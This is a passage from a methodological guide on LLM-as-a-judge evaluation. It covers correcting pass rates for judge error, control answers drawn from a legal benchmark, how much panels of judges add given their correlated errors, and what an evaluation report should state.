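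The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad answers equally often and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the corrected rate. Even with a decent judge, the corrected rate can be impossible by chance. If the judge above passed only 25% of the answers, the corrected rate would be −8%, which people normally report as 0. The formula also doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

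A subtler mistake is to measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's grades. The correction still works if the second model just gives more or fewer good answers, but not if its mistakes are harder for the judge to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with an answer key, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

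| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The usual correction made a wrong conclusion worse. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

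PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts with the pass rate that people gave to a labelled subset of a model's answers. It then adjusts this rate according to how the judge's grades on the other answers differ from its grades on that subset. If the judge is nearly useless, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the result depends mostly on the human labels. PPI++ was the only method here to identify the better model, but it overstated the lead, and the true value lay just outside its interval. It also needs new human labels for every model.

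Using the same grading error rates for every model is especially risky with synthesised references, because they favour the model that supplied the samples. That model and any other therefore each need their own set of labelled answers, with references made in the same way as those in the main test.

### Control answers

Some grading faults can be found without human grading by submitting controls, which are answers whose grades ought to be obvious, along with the real answers. Zubaer and colleagues used controls with the 81 cases in GPBAM. Each case asks for a complete legal opinion and comes with a reference solution from a university course, averaging about 7,000 words. Three judges compare each opinion with the reference, and the grade is the median of their scores.

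The reference solutions scored 100 out of 100 on all 81 cases. A reference solution from a different case scored 0, although it was expert legal writing in the right format. An answer that only repeated the facts of the case also scored 0. So the judges did not reward legal style, length or familiar details alone.

The researchers note that these are the easy cases, since a judge with the reference can tell that an answer is about something else without any legal judgement. The controls anchor the two ends of the scale but don't show that the scores between them are right. To check those scores, the researchers had Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than any of the three judges, grade 21 of the opinions. It ranked them much as the panel did (correlation 0.85), but for every 10 points the panel's score rose, Opus's rose only 5.6. The two agreed about weak opinions but disagreed about better ones,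 where the panel seemed to penalise invented laws and reversed conclusions too lightly. Nobody has graded GPBAM's opinions by hand, so it isn't certain that Opus was right.

A synthesised reference needs further controls, because a reference that wrongly names Jupiter would also get full marks when graded against itself. The last three controls in this table are suggestions that go beyond GPBAM.

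| Control answer | Expected grade | Likely problem if the grade is different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference itself | Full marks | The judge can't apply the scale |
| Another question's reference | Zero | The judge rewards style or length |
| The question restated | Zero | The judge rewards relevant words |
| The reference with one key fact reversed | Low | The judge overlooks contradictions |
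| A second reference from fresh samples | Nearly full marks | The references vary too much |
| A correct answer that a person has checked | High | The reference is wrong or too narrow |

The second reference is useful even when nothing is wrong. If it scores 7 out of 10 against the first, an equally good answer can score about 7 at most, so a candidate's 7 is a better result than it seems.

### Panels of judges

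A panel replaces one judge with several and combines their verdicts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to three sets of questions agreed with human references. The table gives each judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
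| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the price. The prompt accounted for part of GPT-4's deficit, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. But the panel was hardly better than its best member, and it was slightly worse on HotpotQA.

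Later tests with more judges point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with labels from 100 people for each item. The panel was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in three datasets, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. The reason is that judges share errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

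n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the first dataset ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped.

Adding judges quickly stops helping. By the same kind of measure, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes on similar tasks. Choosing different judges was more useful. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges, replaced at most two, and gained up to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. The swaps helped even though the removed judges were among the six best and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, because the strong judges had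 mostly duplicated each other's votes. Finding these swaps required human labels.

In both studies, judges classified sentences without a reference, and people disagree on many of the items. A correct reference should make judging more accurate and might leave fewer errors for judges to share. But errors on quality ratings show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median of three ordinary models repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a decision model called Decider.

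Some evidence favours panels. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study of German exam scripts in which three pooled models agreed with examiners considerably better than the best single model did. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) argues for keeping three judges because any two of them often tie, and even the pair that agreed most often tied on 11.1% of verdicts. This argument is weak, because a third vote always breaks a tie between two yes-or-no verdicts, even if it is cast at random. Human labels are needed to check whether the third judge breaks ties correctly.

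Panels can also look better than they are if the comparison with people is unfair. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how the average of five judges seemed closer to the average of three people than one person was to a single colleague. But averaging removes noise, so the panel had an easier target. Measured against the same average of two other people, one person was closer than the panel on subjective criteria. Adding judges helped, but on those criteria the panel's average converged on grades that differed from the human ones.

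A panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone who has no labels to show which judge is best. In 2024, most people would have chosen GPT-4, which was the worst of the four single judges on two of the three question sets. With a few hundred labels, picking the best judge may work as well and cost less. If all the panel's judges receive the same synthesised reference, the panel reduces only the judge's part of the variance formula and leaves s_R²/m unchanged. Giving each judge a different reference would be a better use of the same calls.

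### What to report

Readers can interpret a grade only if they know how it came about. A report should include:

- the exact version of every model that answered, supplied samples, wrote references or judged, and whether any of them are related
- the full prompts, including the grading scale and what the judge should do with the reference
- the temperature for each step, and any truncation such as top-p
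- the number of questions, samples per reference, references per question and judge calls per reference
- how often the samples agreed, and how the control answers scored
- the number of human labels, how well the people agreed, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model it graded
- the pass rate before and after any correction, with intervals.

Grades can shift when a provider changes the grading model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and a provider withdrew access to one version during the study. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals detected four of the five shifts.

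As Fiedler recommends, a report should state whether an interval covers variation from repeated judge calls, new questions or new human labels, because each gives a different width. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues show that treating these votes as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For their ten open-weight judges, even a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

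A short statement of the invented 60% pass rate might read: "The judge passed 60% of 1,000 answers, one per question, each graded once against its own reference synthesised from eight samples. Two people labelled 200 further answers from the same model without seeing the references. The judge passed 90% of the 100 answers they labelled good and 30% of the 100 they labelled bad. The corrected pass rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60% that accounts for variation in the questions chosen, the references, the judge's verdicts and the labelled answers."
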